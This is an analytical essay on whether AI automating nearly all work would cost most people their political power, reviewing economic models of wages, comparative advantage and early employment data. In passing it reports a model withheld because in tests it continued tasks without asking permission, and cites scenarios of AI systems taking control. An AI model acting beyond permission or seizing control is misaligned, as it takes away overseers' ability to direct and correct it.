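# Would economic irrelevance under advanced AI cost most people their political power?

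## The argument and its terms

The economic irrelevance argument starts from the prediction that artificial intelligence (AI) and robots will come to do nearly all the work an economy runs on. If they do, the argument goes, most people will lose their political power along with their economic role, because those in power will no longer depend on them as workers, taxpayers, officials or soldiers. A small group of people who own the machines, have privileged access to them or have enhanced their own bodies and brains would keep their power and perhaps gain more.

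Several writers have made versions of the argument. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has warned of a "useless class". *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a long academic treatment, argues that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well partly because they could not run without people, and that machines could remove that dependence. Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, voices a similar worry in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thinks democracy ultimately depends on the economy's need for the whole population. Borretti, in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, makes the case in terms of strikes and mutinies.

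These writers don't all set out the same steps. Put together, the argument has five premises:

1. Machines will do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people.
2. Most people's political power has rested largely on being needed.
3. Votes, law, transfers (state payments such as a basic income) and ownership will not hold once that need ends.
4. AI makes it cheaper to suppress or divide those who object.
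5. A minority joined to AI keeps what the others lose.

The premise about machines is a forecast about technology and cost, while the premise about people being needed is a claim about history, so good evidence for one has very little bearing on the other. Someone could expect machines to take over all work and still think that constitutions and habits would preserve democracy.

The writers disagree on the premise about a minority. Amodei fears that a few people will control government policy through sheer wealth. Kulveit and colleagues think a great deal of power could pass to the AI systems, and Borretti suspects that the few humans commanding the machines would not stay in charge for long. One can consistently believe that the majority would lose its power and that no human minority would keep it.

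The premise about machines may also be stronger than the argument requires. Borretti imagines a future without mass unemployment, where people have moved into craft, hospitality, performance and personal care. Borretti argues that they would still be powerless, because nobody could force a government to make concessions by refusing to brew craft beer. On that view, the argument requires only that machines take over the work whose stoppage would cause real harm.

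### AI agents and AGI

An AI agent is software that works through several steps on its own to reach a goal someone has given it, using tools such as a web browser or an email account. CBS News' *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know* lists booking a reservation and managing a calendar as typical tasks.

"AGI", for artificial general intelligence, has no settled meaning. OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted in Caporal's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, includes all valuable work rather than most, but says AGI exists once people know how to get that work done with some finite amount of computing, even if the computing costs too much to be worth using. In September 2026 OpenAI's president Greg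 Brockman and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang both said that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, but AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test.

Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) distinguishes AI that does well-specified tasks while a person watches from AI that people can trust to work unsupervised. The irrelevance argument depends on the second kind, since the first still needs people to supervise it. By that standard, the argument's premise about machines is not yet met. In late September 2026, OpenAI held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because in tests it sometimes continued tasks without asking permission.

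### Economic irrelevance and leverage

A person is economically irrelevant when their labour adds so little beyond what machines supply that nobody with power would lose much if that person stopped working. Restrepo closes by saying that if half of all workers stopped today, the economy would collapse, but in the AGI world of his model nobody would miss them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies the same test of what happens when people stop working, but disputes his answer, arguing that people would still have to check the machines' work.

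Leverage is the harm a group can do to those in power by withholding work, taxes, obedience or military service. Economic irrelevance removes the part of leverage that comes from work. Borretti contrasts truck drivers, who can halt a country by striking, with podcasters, whose strike would halt nothing. He adds that leverage is of little use to people who cannot act together. Medieval peasants grew all the food, but they could rarely use this leverage because they were poor, scattered and illiterate. His rule of thumb is that a group has power if it can coordinate and can threaten either violence or the withdrawal of its work. Automation would remove the threat to withdraw work, and cheap surveillance, which belongs to the premise about suppression, would make coordination harder.

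Economic irrelevance is different from unemployment. Borretti's podcasters are economically irrelevant even though they all have jobs. An electrician may be unemployed only because of a recession, in a country that still needs electricians to keep the power on.

Low pay is also different from economic irrelevance, because a wage tends to reflect what an employer would lose by doing without one worker, while leverage depends on what happens when a great many stop work at once. A city can replace one refuse collector cheaply, but it could be in serious trouble within a fortnight if they all stayed at home.

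The labour share, meaning the fraction of national income paid for work rather than to owners of capital, takes more care. In Restrepo's model each worker ends up earning what it would cost to do the same work by computer. If $H$ is the computing needed to replicate all human work and $Q$ is the computing the machines supply, labour's share of income can be no larger than

$$\frac{H}{Q+H}.$$

Suppose $H$ is 60 units and $Q$ is 40, which puts the ceiling at 60 percent. If $Q$ grows to 5,940, the ceiling drops to 1 percent. Each worker still replaces as much computing as before and, once the price of computing has settled, earns as much. Restrepo finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, provided that computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs. The labour share can therefore collapse even with good pay and full employment.

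Labour's share of income is not a reliable measure of workers' leverage either. In the model's end state, human and machine work simply add together, so if everybody stopped working, the economy would lose roughly what it had been paying them, which in this example is at most 1 percent of output. Today, people and machines depend on each other. Labour receives around 60 percent of US income, by Kulveit and colleagues' figures, but a complete stoppage would reduce output by far more than that because very little would get made.

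### Political disempowerment

Political disempowerment is the loss of people's ability to influence collective decisions, whether or not they keep the vote or a good income. Among its many possible causes, Bales mentions in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* a group that uses AI to seize power, a world too complex for people to understand or shape, and AI systems that take control themselves. The irrelevance argument concerns the loss of influence that would follow if people were no longer needed.

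Disempowerment has to be defined separately from leverage. If it meant having no leverage, the argument would be true by definition. Pensioners show that a group can have political power without leverage. Borretti himself raises them as a difficulty, since they have no jobs to walk out of and he calls them the most powerful group in every Western country. He explains their power by saying that the people who do have the jobs and the guns prefer to avoid chaos. He may be right, but this claim about how power works needs evidence.

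Poverty is also a separate matter from political power. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) proposes giving displaced workers a small share of the fast-growing output that AGI would bring. That could abolish poverty, but it would leave open who decides the size of the share and what the recipients could do if someone cut it. The blogger jesswhittles makes the same point about basic income in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, saying that getting money to people without jobs is a different problem from making sure they have power.

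Inequality is a gap between people, and it can be wide even in a country whose rulers still fear the voters. If everyone draws the same stipend from a ruler nobody can remove, they are equal to one another but have no political say. Amodei treats inequality and concentrated power as separate problems for much the same reason. In his account, wealth becomes a political danger when a few people have enough of it to steer policy and everyone else has lost the economic leverage to push back.

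Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may even grow richer, but their influence shrinks. Their most concrete example is Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whom now make more elaborate traditional art than before, share their knowledge more widely through digital media and have stronger ties between tribes, yet remain marginal within the states that govern them.

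In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to secure even basic needs. In a hypothetical example, AI-run businesses outbid households for land, energy and raw materials, so a family cannot afford necessities even though the economy is richer than ever by the usual statistics. Relative disempowerment would be harder to notice, since growth and rising comfort would hide it. It could also come first, because people who have lost their influence have little power to object when businesses start buying up the land and energy.

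### Three people

Economic irrelevance as defined above concerns only labour, and ownership can give people political power without it. A rich heir who has never worked has no labour to withdraw, but he can fund candidates, hire lobbyists and move his money abroad. His position does depend on courts and police continuing to enforce his property rights. Because ownership can replace labour as a source of power, the third premise has to address it explicitly, and the fifth includes owners in the surviving minority.

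The badly paid nurse is the reverse case. Her income is low, but she and her colleagues have considerable leverage together because the hospital closes if they walk out. They may still not get their way, since a government may ban the strike or wait it out. Now suppose that machines can run the ward but patients will pay extra for a human at the bedside. Borretti quotes the economist Alex Imas, who expects this kind of work to last and includes nursing in it. The nurse might then stay employed and earn more than she does today, but she would lose her leverage, because a strike would inconvenience some patients but not close the hospital.

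The well-paid employee whose firm could replace her tomorrow is harder to classify, because the answer depends on what would replace her. If it is another person with the same training, she has no leverage alone, but her profession may have plenty, and she is in the same position as almost every worker in history. If it is a machine that could also replace all her colleagues, the whole profession is economically irrelevant, even if salaries are still good. She keeps her vote in both cases, and the third premise concerns whether that vote would still have any influence. For political purposes, then, irrelevance is a property of groups, since an employer's ability to do without any one worker has never been much evidence of whether a country can do without all of them.

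### Why labour income is a poor measure of power

It is tempting to reduce all this to one number. Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, defines "human economic power" as the human part of all labour income, counting the wages of AGI as labour income too:

$$P_h = \frac{w_h L_h}{w_h L_h + w_{AGI} L_{AGI}}$$

Here $w_h$ and $w_{AGI}$ are the wages of human and AGI labour, and $L_h$ and $L_{AGI}$ are the amounts of each. Stiefenhofer concludes that $P_h$ falls towards zero as AGI takes over the work, and interprets this as a collapse of human agency in economic decisions.

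The formula has no term for votes, legal rights, the ability to strike or the ownership of capital. The heir and the pensioner both score zero. Two countries with identical wages get identical scores even if one of them imprisons nurses for striking and the other lets them strike. Stiefenhofer also argues that power passes to the owners of AGI, who are human. The measure therefore shows human power vanishing when, by his own account, some humans have nearly all of it.

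The formula itself also has a problem, because short of complete automation, $P_h$, the index of human economic power, rises as AGI's wage falls. Stiefenhofer assumes that human wages decay exponentially, at a rate $\lambda$, as AGI's share of the work grows, and that AGI's own wage moves towards a final level that is "typically approaching zero". If $\lambda = 5$ and AGI does nine tenths of the work, human wages fall to about 1 percent of their original level. If AGI's final wage equals the original human wage, as his calculation for full automation implicitly assumes, $P_h$ is about 0.1 percent. If AGI's final wage is a ten-thousandth of that, which is closer to his own description, $P_h$ is about 93 percent. The index would then show people with nearly all the economic power, even though they would be doing a tenth of the work at a hundredth of their old wage.

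Labour's share of national income, the more familiar statistic, avoids this arithmetic problem but still doesn't reflect changes in political power. Kulveit and colleagues note that the US share has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. In that time, American women won a constitutional right to vote and Black Americans in the South won an enforceable one.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest looking at a wider set of signs, including the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the role of AI in legal processes and security forces, and how much traditional democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes. The last of these is closest to political disempowerment itself. It is probably also the hardest to measure, because a researcher would have to find cases where the public and the powerful wanted different things and see who got their way.

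## When human labour would stop being needed

Economists who study automation usually treat production as a long list of tasks. A baker mixes dough, watches the oven, serves customers and orders flour, and a machine can take over one of these tasks without taking over the others. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides work more finely, so that teaching an economics class includes preparing slides, interpreting students' questions and reading their facial expressions. On this view, the premise that machines will do nearly all work is a prediction about how many tasks will be left for people and what those tasks will pay.

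When a bakery gets a machine to mix its dough, the people who used to mix it have to compete for the remaining work, which pushes wages down. Economists call this displacement. But bread also gets cheaper, so the bakery may sell more of it and need more staff at the counter. Over longer periods, people invent new tasks. Autor (2024) points out that typesetting and fur-trapping once paid well, and that oncologists, software engineers and patent lawyers did not exist until innovations created a need for them. So far, new work has more than made up for the work lost. The economics blogger Noah Smith noted in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) that the median American earned about 50 percent more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation.

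Korinek and Suh doubt that new jobs will always keep people employed, because new jobs tend to recombine old tasks. Their example is prompt engineering, the work of writing instructions for AI systems. It consists of deciding what one wants, typing a request, reading the answer and judging it, all of which people did long before AI systems existed. If machines could do all these basic tasks, they could do the new job as soon as it appeared.

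### Why AI might break the pattern

Machines took over much physical labour in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and computers later took over much routine data processing. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2019), Korinek and Stiglitz observe that both changes left large areas of work that only people could do, so displaced workers could move into other jobs. In their conference slides, *Artificial Intelligence, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution* (2018), they contrast two views. One is that AI is just the latest wave of automation, which will replace some jobs and create others. The other is that AI will replace people in thinking, their last advantage over machines, and that AGI would make human labour redundant.

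Technology can also cause unemployment without AGI, and Korinek and Stiglitz describe two main ways this could happen. Workers may be out of a job for a while as they move from one kind of work to another. Employers may also pay above the going rate to motivate their staff (an "efficiency wage") and then hire fewer people than want to work.

In the early 1980s, the economist Wassily Leontief compared human workers to horses. Tractors had first reduced and then eliminated the role of horses in farming, and he expected the role of human workers to shrink in the same way.

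People outlasted horses in the workforce because they could move from muscle work to office work, while a horse could do little except pull and carry. But AGI can by definition do office work too, so this reply to the horse comparison doesn't show that people would still be needed.

Smith replies instead that horses lost out because they needed stables on urban land and people to look after them, and their owners could make more money by using that land and labour for something else. This happened even though pulling things remained the horses' comparative advantage and their feed was getting cheaper. Smith sees much the same danger for people that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which is that AI companies would outbid households for energy. But he thinks most governments would step in first, by taxing AI's owners or limiting how much energy AI could use.

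He is probably right about today's democracies. People own their labour, many own homes or pensions, and they can vote, none of which was true of horses. But a reply that relies on governments protecting their citizens assumes that citizens would still have political influence, which is the point in dispute. So the horse comparison can't settle the matter either way. It does show that being able to do useful work is not enough if someone else controls the resources one needs to live.

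### What comparative advantage guarantees

Smith's main argument is that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better than them at everything. He relies on comparative advantage, the principle that a less productive party still gains from doing the work where its disadvantage is smallest. A venture capitalist who types faster than anyone else will still hire a typist, because typing would take time away from deals.

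In his main example, an AI doctor provides $1,000 of value in a one-hour appointment and a human doctor provides $200. The same computing power could produce $2,000 of value if it were used for electrical engineering. Using it for the appointment would waste $1,000, so it makes sense to leave medicine to the human. The example works because computing power is limited and the human doctor doesn't use any.

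Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published by the research group Epoch AI, argues that comparative advantage guarantees there will be work worth paying people to do, but that the pay may be less than they need to stay alive. The blog post *Why I'm worried about job loss* adds that comparative advantage doesn't determine how many jobs there will be or how the gains will be distributed.

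Suppose a person makes 4 units of some product in an hour, while a machine makes 100 and costs $2 an hour. The machine makes each unit for 2 cents, so an employer facing competition won't pay a person more than 2 cents per unit. Four units an hour means that the wage can be no higher than $0.08. Now suppose that computing power is so scarce that the machine costs $200 an hour. Each unit costs $2, and the cap on the wage rises to $8. In general,

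$$w \le \frac{h}{m}\, p$$

where $h$ is what the person makes in an hour, $m$ is what the machine makes and $p$ is the price of an hour of machine time. Comparative advantage leads the person to the job where $h/m$ is largest. If the same person were a fifth as productive as the machine at some other job, the cap there would be $0.40 with cheap computing and $40 with scarce computing.

Whether someone could live on these wages depends on prices. If a unit cost 2 cents, an hourly wage of $0.08 would buy the four units the person made in that hour, just as $8 would if a unit cost $2. But the gap between the two wages matters for things that machines can't make cheaply, such as land. If rent stayed at $1,000 a month, a person earning $8 an hour would cover it in 125 hours, while a person earning $0.08 would need 12,500 hours, more than there are in a year. So Barnett's warning is most serious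 if computing is cheap and land or energy is not. Smith accepts this. When he reposted his essay two years later, he stressed that good jobs were possible rather than certain, and that they depended on limits that apply to AI but not to people. He now favours laws to stop data centres from using up too much land and energy.

Even the guarantee of some work holds only if dealing with people costs almost nothing. The machine in the example can make four units in 2.4 minutes. If instructing a person and checking the results took 3 minutes of machine time every hour, the person would not be worth employing even for free. A higher price for computing would not help, because it would raise the cost of supervision in the same proportion. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, objects more generally that his model's simplifying assumptions break down under strong AI.

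How scarce computing will be is an empirical question. Smith argues that the price of computing can't fall to nothing, because a richer society will always find more valuable things to do with AI. But the value of the best use sets the price only when nobody can build more machines. If companies can keep building them, competition pushes the price down towards the cost of making and running one more. Smith replies that chip factories are very hard to build, and that the cost of one has been doubling about every four years.

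The figures in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* support both sides. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents at once using the most advanced models. The world workforce is more than three billion, so computing may well stay scarce for some years. But Epoch AI also finds that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, on five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill. At that rate, the $8 wage cap would fall to about 62 cents after one year and 5 cents after two. Progress on benchmarks may not carry over to ordinary jobs, and prices may not keep falling so fast, but it would be unwise to count on scarce computing to hold wages up for decades.

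### A race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh model how wages would change on the way to AGI. Each task in the model has a level of complexity, and machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time. On those tasks, one unit of capital does as much as one worker. The tasks are complements, meaning that more of one can't make up for the absence of another. For example, a lecturer with excellent slides still has to answer questions.

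Let $\Phi$ be the fraction of tasks that machines can do, $K$ the amount of capital and $A$ the overall level of technology, and set the number of workers at 1. At the degree of complementarity that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, output $Y$ and the wage $w$ are

$$Y = \frac{A}{\dfrac{\Phi^2}{K} + (1-\Phi)^2}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\Phi)^2\, Y^2}{A}.$$

Automation pushes the wage up by raising output, and pushes it down by reducing $1-\Phi$, the fraction of tasks reserved for people. If the capital stock doesn't change, the wage rises at first and later falls.

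These equations hold only while labour is scarce. If there are ten units of capital for every worker, people supply one eleventh of all the effort in the economy. Once fewer than one eleventh of tasks need a human, some people have to do jobs that machines can also do. Competition then pulls everyone's pay down to what a unit of capital earns, which is $A$. In a version with ten units of capital per worker and stronger complementarity, wages rise until machines can do a little over 80 percent of tasks, then fall by about 85 percent by the time machines can do 91 percent.

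In the model, the wage collapses to a floor of $A$, which is also what workers would earn if machines could do nothing. Workers therefore lose everything that earlier machines had added to their pay. With the values Korinek and Suh choose for their simulations, the wage starts at about 1.40 and the floor is 0.50, nearly two thirds lower.

The model also implies that people could be poorly paid before they become economically irrelevant. At 91 percent automation, wages have already collapsed, but people still do 9 percent of the tasks and the economy can't produce anything without them, so a general strike would be as damaging as ever. People lose that collective leverage only at full automation, when output becomes $A(K+1)$ and stopping all human work would reduce output by one eleventh in this example.

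The analysis so far has held the amount of capital fixed. In practice, automation makes investment more profitable, and more capital makes labour scarce again, so the long-run result depends on whether automation or capital advances faster. With Korinek and Suh's values, capital can grow by 18 percent a year in the long run. If machines take over up to 9 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, wages grow at twice the rate of automation. Automating 1 percent of those tasks a year, for example, gives wage growth of 2 percent. Between 9 and 18 percent, wages still grow, but their growth slows as automation speeds up, falling to 6 percent a year when the automation rate is 15 percent. Above 18 percent, wages collapse to the floor.

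In that middle range, Korinek and Suh's proposition gives a labour share that converges to one. This seems to be a mistake, because if wages grow by 6 percent a year while the economy grows by 18 percent, labour's share must shrink towards zero. As in Restrepo's model, workers can be paid well even as labour's share vanishes, though here some tasks always need a human.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

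| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year | They rise indefinitely, at a pace similar to the past century's |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
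| Bout of automation | A large fraction of tasks quickly, with a long tail of harder ones left over | They collapse, then begin to recover around year 9 |

Which of these scenarios is right depends mostly on how complex human tasks are, and that is an assumption rather than a measurement. If their complexity has no upper limit, there will always be some work left for people, but if the limits of the human brain cap it, machines will eventually exceed that cap. The 5- and 20-year periods come from a 2023 estimate by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton.

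Scarce natural resources make the outlook worse. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed input, such as minerals, that receives 10 percent of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and labour stops being scarce after about 25. The fixed input reduces the return on further investment, so capital can't keep up with automation. Automating research would have the opposite effect, because better technology raises $A$ and therefore wages. Korinek and Suh expect both forces to matter but have not combined them in one model, so their net effect is unknown.

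### Essential and inessential work

Restrepo concentrates on the destination. He assumes that AGI, as he defines it, arrives and that the supply of computing grows without limit. The amount of any type of work that gets done is

$$X = L + \frac{Q}{\alpha}$$

where $L$ is human labour, $Q$ is the computing devoted to that work and $\alpha$ is the computing needed to replace one unit of labour. Physical jobs fit the same equation if $Q$ includes the energy that machines use.

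Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and its price will rise without limit if it doesn't. His examples include producing food and energy, delivering goods, policing and national security. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, such as hospitality, crafts, literature and perhaps the judging of court cases. He shows that computers will eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, possibly alongside some people, while people may keep some of the supplementary work.

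Comparative advantage need not reserve any essential work for people, because the supply of human labour is fixed. If only people grew food, food production would stay the same while everything else expanded, and it would soon be profitable to use computers on farms too. Restrepo compares this to trade between a small country and a very large one. The small country may specialise, but the large one makes both goods and sets their relative price.

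Once computers do all the bottleneck work, total output is

$$Y = A\Big(Q + \sum_s c_s H_s\Big) + N.$$

Here $Q$ is all the computing in the economy, $H_s$ is the number of people with skill $s$, and $c_s$ is the most computing one of those people can save by working. $A$ is now the value of a unit of computing, and $N$ is the contribution of people whose supplementary work nobody automates. People who compete with computers earn $A c_s$. The worker in the earlier example saves one twenty-fifth of an hour of machine time per hour worked, and so earns one twenty-fifth of the price of an hour of machine time.

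People doing the supplementary work earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise someone would replace them. Restrepo concludes that such work could provide steady jobs but not steadily growing wages. Labour's share of income could shrink to almost nothing as $Q$ grows. He cites an estimate that the economy's computing could eventually reach $10^{54}$ operations per second, compared with about $10^{28}$ for ten billion human brains, using his highest estimate of a brain's computing power.

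By the same measure, machines still have far less computing power than all human brains combined. Restrepo puts the machines' present total at about $10^{21}$ operations per second, while eight billion brains would come to almost $10^{26}$ even at $10^{16}$ each. This comparison probably overstates the gap, because a computer doesn't need to imitate a whole brain to do a person's job. A calculator, for example, does arithmetic with a tiny fraction of the computation a brain needs.

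Restrepo's finding that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI is compatible with Korinek and Suh's wage collapse, although it sounds much more optimistic. His proof imagines a group of workers who move to a zone without AGI and carry on producing as before. They would make at least what they used to earn. If a competitive economy does better by keeping them outside the zone, it must therefore be paying them at least that much. But the proof starts from an economy with no computing, and Korinek and Suh's floor is likewise the wage in an economy where machines do nothing. Restrepo's result therefore doesn't rule out a large fall from today's wages, which already benefit from a great deal of machinery. His result also fails if workers in the zone have to outbid AI companies for land and energy, though he expects AGI to expand the supply of both.

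Wages also depend on what limits automation. If computing is the limiting factor, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If firms have plenty of computing and are waiting for better software, each breakthrough can cause sudden losses. A group of workers is hit hardest when software becomes able to do the last task that only they could do, because their pay then drops to the cost of the computing that replaces them and they have no better-paid task to move to.

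### What could keep human work valuable

The premise would fail most simply if machines remained unable to do some essential tasks. In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, people do a shrinking share of tasks, but nothing can be produced without them, so they keep both their pay and their leverage.

But those benefits might not reach everyone. When workers in Korinek and Suh's model differ in the most complex task they can do, a shrinking group at the top earns more and more while everyone else's pay collapses. A few indispensable specialists would have plenty of leverage, but this would not give the rest of the population any.

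Slow progress in robotics could protect physical work for a while. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes an extreme case in which AI makes the economy 32 percent larger by 2030. In that case, wages in cognitive occupations end up 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, wages elsewhere grow faster than they otherwise would, and workers move from office work into other occupations. Electricians and truck drivers have more leverage than most office workers, so slow progress in robotics would preserve much of what matters for political power. This protection would be temporary, because, as Korinek and Suh point out, the AI techniques now automating office work are also improving robots.

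Governments can also require that humans do certain jobs. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that a society keeps for people even after machines can do it, such as the work of priests, judges and lawmakers. If there are enough of these jobs, labour stays scarce and wages keep growing. In one simulation, a government slows automation from year 14 to maximise wage growth, and wages rise exponentially instead of collapsing. The country loses little output at first, but eventually gives up almost all the output it could have had.

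Such rules would also be difficult to defend if AI did the work better, for example if AI judges proved clearly fairer than human ones. Workers also need bargaining power to win these rules. In *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, Dorrell describes how striking American dockworkers failed to win a total ban on automation but secured protection against fully automated equipment. Hollywood screenwriters won limits on AI in scriptwriting after a strike in 2023. Both groups won these protections while employers still needed their labour, and workers who wait until machines can do their jobs will have much less to bargain with.

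Some customers also want a person to do the work. Dorrell quotes the economist Daniel Susskind, who thinks people may prefer human artists, teachers and psychologists, and may feel a moral duty to keep humans involved in medicine and politics. Susskind accepts that these preferences could change as AI improves. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, calls this kind of work the "relational sector".

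Restrepo is sceptical about how far the preference for human workers would go. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. He assumes that enough computing could make up for that lack, so even a therapist's wage has a cap. That seems convincing for medicine, where people mainly want to get well. It is less convincing for a live concert or a confession to a priest, where some people specifically want a human and no amount of computing would replace one. Wages for that sort of work would have no such cap and could grow along with other people's incomes. Smith imagines a society so rich that its wealthier members would happily pay $300 for a haircut.

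How many people could make a living this way depends on how much of their income the rich would spend on human company and how many workers would compete for the work. If most of the workforce crowded into these jobs, pay could fall even though no machine could do them.

### People may lose the skills they have

The models treat human ability as fixed while machines improve. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that human ability could fall, so that AI catches up with people sooner than expected. His example is AlphaCode, Google DeepMind's programming system. An early version matched the median entrant in coding competitions, and a 2023 version beat 85 percent of entrants. If this news convinces enough teenagers that learning to code is pointless, the unchanged system might beat 95 percent of the next generation. Firms would then use it more, which would discourage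 the generation after that.

Carvalho suggests three other ways the decline could spread. Skills support one another, so a student who leaves mathematics to AI may become worse at the creative research that builds on it. People learn from classmates, neighbours and colleagues, so when some stop learning, others learn less. And in a neighbourhood where few adults work, children have fewer chances to learn habits such as punctuality and persistence from them. He points to the fall in literacy in Europe after the Western Roman Empire collapsed, and to Indigenous societies that lost long-established ways of life under colonial rule.

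In the wage example, if a person's output fell from 4 units an hour to 2, their wage cap would fall from $0.08 to $0.04. They would also stop being worth supervising once supervision took 1.2 minutes of machine time per hour, rather than 2.4. So a loss of skill would reduce pay and make it more likely that people had no work at all. The loss would also be hard to reverse, since a country that wanted to go back to human engineers would first need people who could teach engineering.

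The evidence for this spiral is much weaker than the evidence for its parts. Carvalho cites research showing that peers affect how well students do and that learning one language makes it easier to learn another. No study he cites shows a whole population losing its skills because of AI, and some find that AI makes customer support staff and programmers more productive. He presents the collapse as an unlikely but very bad outcome. The historical cases involved conquest or the breakdown of a state, which did great damage apart from any new technology. Ambitious students could also have a strong reason to study harder if pay keeps rising for work that machines still can't do. A widening gap between a skilled few and everyone else may be more likely than a collapse, but it would still leave most people less able to compete.

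### No work, badly paid work and work that nobody depends on

"Machines can do everything" could mean three different things for workers. People would have no work if supervising them cost more than their output was worth, or if the only wages on offer were too low to live on or lower than the benefits they could get without working. In both models, everyone who wants to work can find something to do, so the models don't show that AGI must lead to the joblessness most people imagine.

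Barnett warns about work at very low pay, which becomes more likely if computing gets cheap while land and energy stay expensive. Low pay need not mean poverty. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse but most people to become much better off, because they will also have income from sources such as investments. This conclusion depends on people having such income, and the writers have an interest in it because their company works on automating labour. Before full automation, badly paid people might also keep their leverage by doing the few tasks that nothing could run without.

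The remaining possibility is that people have well-paid work that nobody powerful depends on, as in the future Borretti imagines. Human doctors might keep their patients because computing power was more valuable in other uses, and cooks, actors and hairdressers might do well because rich customers liked having them around. Unemployment could be low and wages higher than now, but a general strike would not stop the machines that ran the farms, the power stations and the police.

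## What employment data show so far

No country has automated nearly all its work, so employment data can't yet show whether that will happen. They can show whether employers have begun to need fewer people, and in which jobs. Workers whose tasks AI can do may still have their jobs, and workers who have lost their jobs may still matter to the economy, so claims of job loss and of economic irrelevance each need their own evidence.

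### Exposure, displacement and irrelevance

An occupation is exposed to AI if AI could do many of its tasks or help with them, as is true of translation but not roofing. Displacement happens when employers dismiss people, or hire fewer of them, because of AI. Exposure doesn't always lead to displacement, because cheaper translation may attract enough new customers to keep translators busy. A translator who does lose her job might retrain as a nurse, and a hospital would then depend on her. Displacement leads to economic irrelevance only if it spreads so far that hardly any group of workers could do serious harm by stopping work.

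Researchers disagree on how to measure jobs' exposure to AI. Some estimate which tasks a language model could do, while others count how often people use AI for those tasks. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences*, a political science preprint from May 2026, finds that models of which occupations and sectors are vulnerable "differ widely in their forecasts". It suggests this may be why public opinion is unsettled. Many people fear that AI will take their own job, yet a majority seems optimistic about its overall impact, and answers vary by cohort and by how the survey frames the question.

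### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence of possible displacement comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Their main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time American employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared how their employment changed after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

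The data show no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent overall, and by about 4 percent in the group of occupations most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three.

These two changes produce the study's headline figure of 19 percent. For every 1,000 young people who had exposed jobs in 2022, about 890 had them in 2026. If exposed jobs had grown as fast as the others, there would have been 1,100. The shortfall of 210 is 19 percent of 1,100. Nearly half of that shortfall reflects growth in other jobs rather than losses in the exposed ones. Total employment in this age group fell by only about 2 percent.

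This happened mostly because firms hired fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs did not leave or lose those jobs more often than before. Workers over 30 showed no comparable gap. Base pay has hardly diverged either, although the records leave out bonuses and company shares.

The best evidence that AI has reduced young people's employment comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations in which users of Anthropic's model Claude mostly asked it to do tasks for them with occupations in which they mostly asked it to help them do the tasks themselves. Young people's employment fell in the first group, but there was no similar decline in the second. A general slump in office hiring would not obviously produce that pattern. One possible explanation is that AI can replace textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge from experience, and new graduates have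 mostly textbook knowledge.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 18 percentage points behind that in the least exposed, but they do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap halves once they account for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees. This is hard to interpret, because AI may be affecting educated workers by replacing what they learned at university.

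Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was about 13 points in the ADP sample but only about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large national government survey, and the smaller gap could be due to chance. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. The national effect could therefore be much smaller than 19 percent, although this comparison ends before the gap most recently widened.

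### Remote work as a rival explanation

Many of the jobs that AI could affect are also jobs people can do from home. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that researchers may have blamed AI for the effects of remote work. For example, new employees who rarely meet their colleagues may be harder to train, which would make firms prefer experienced people.

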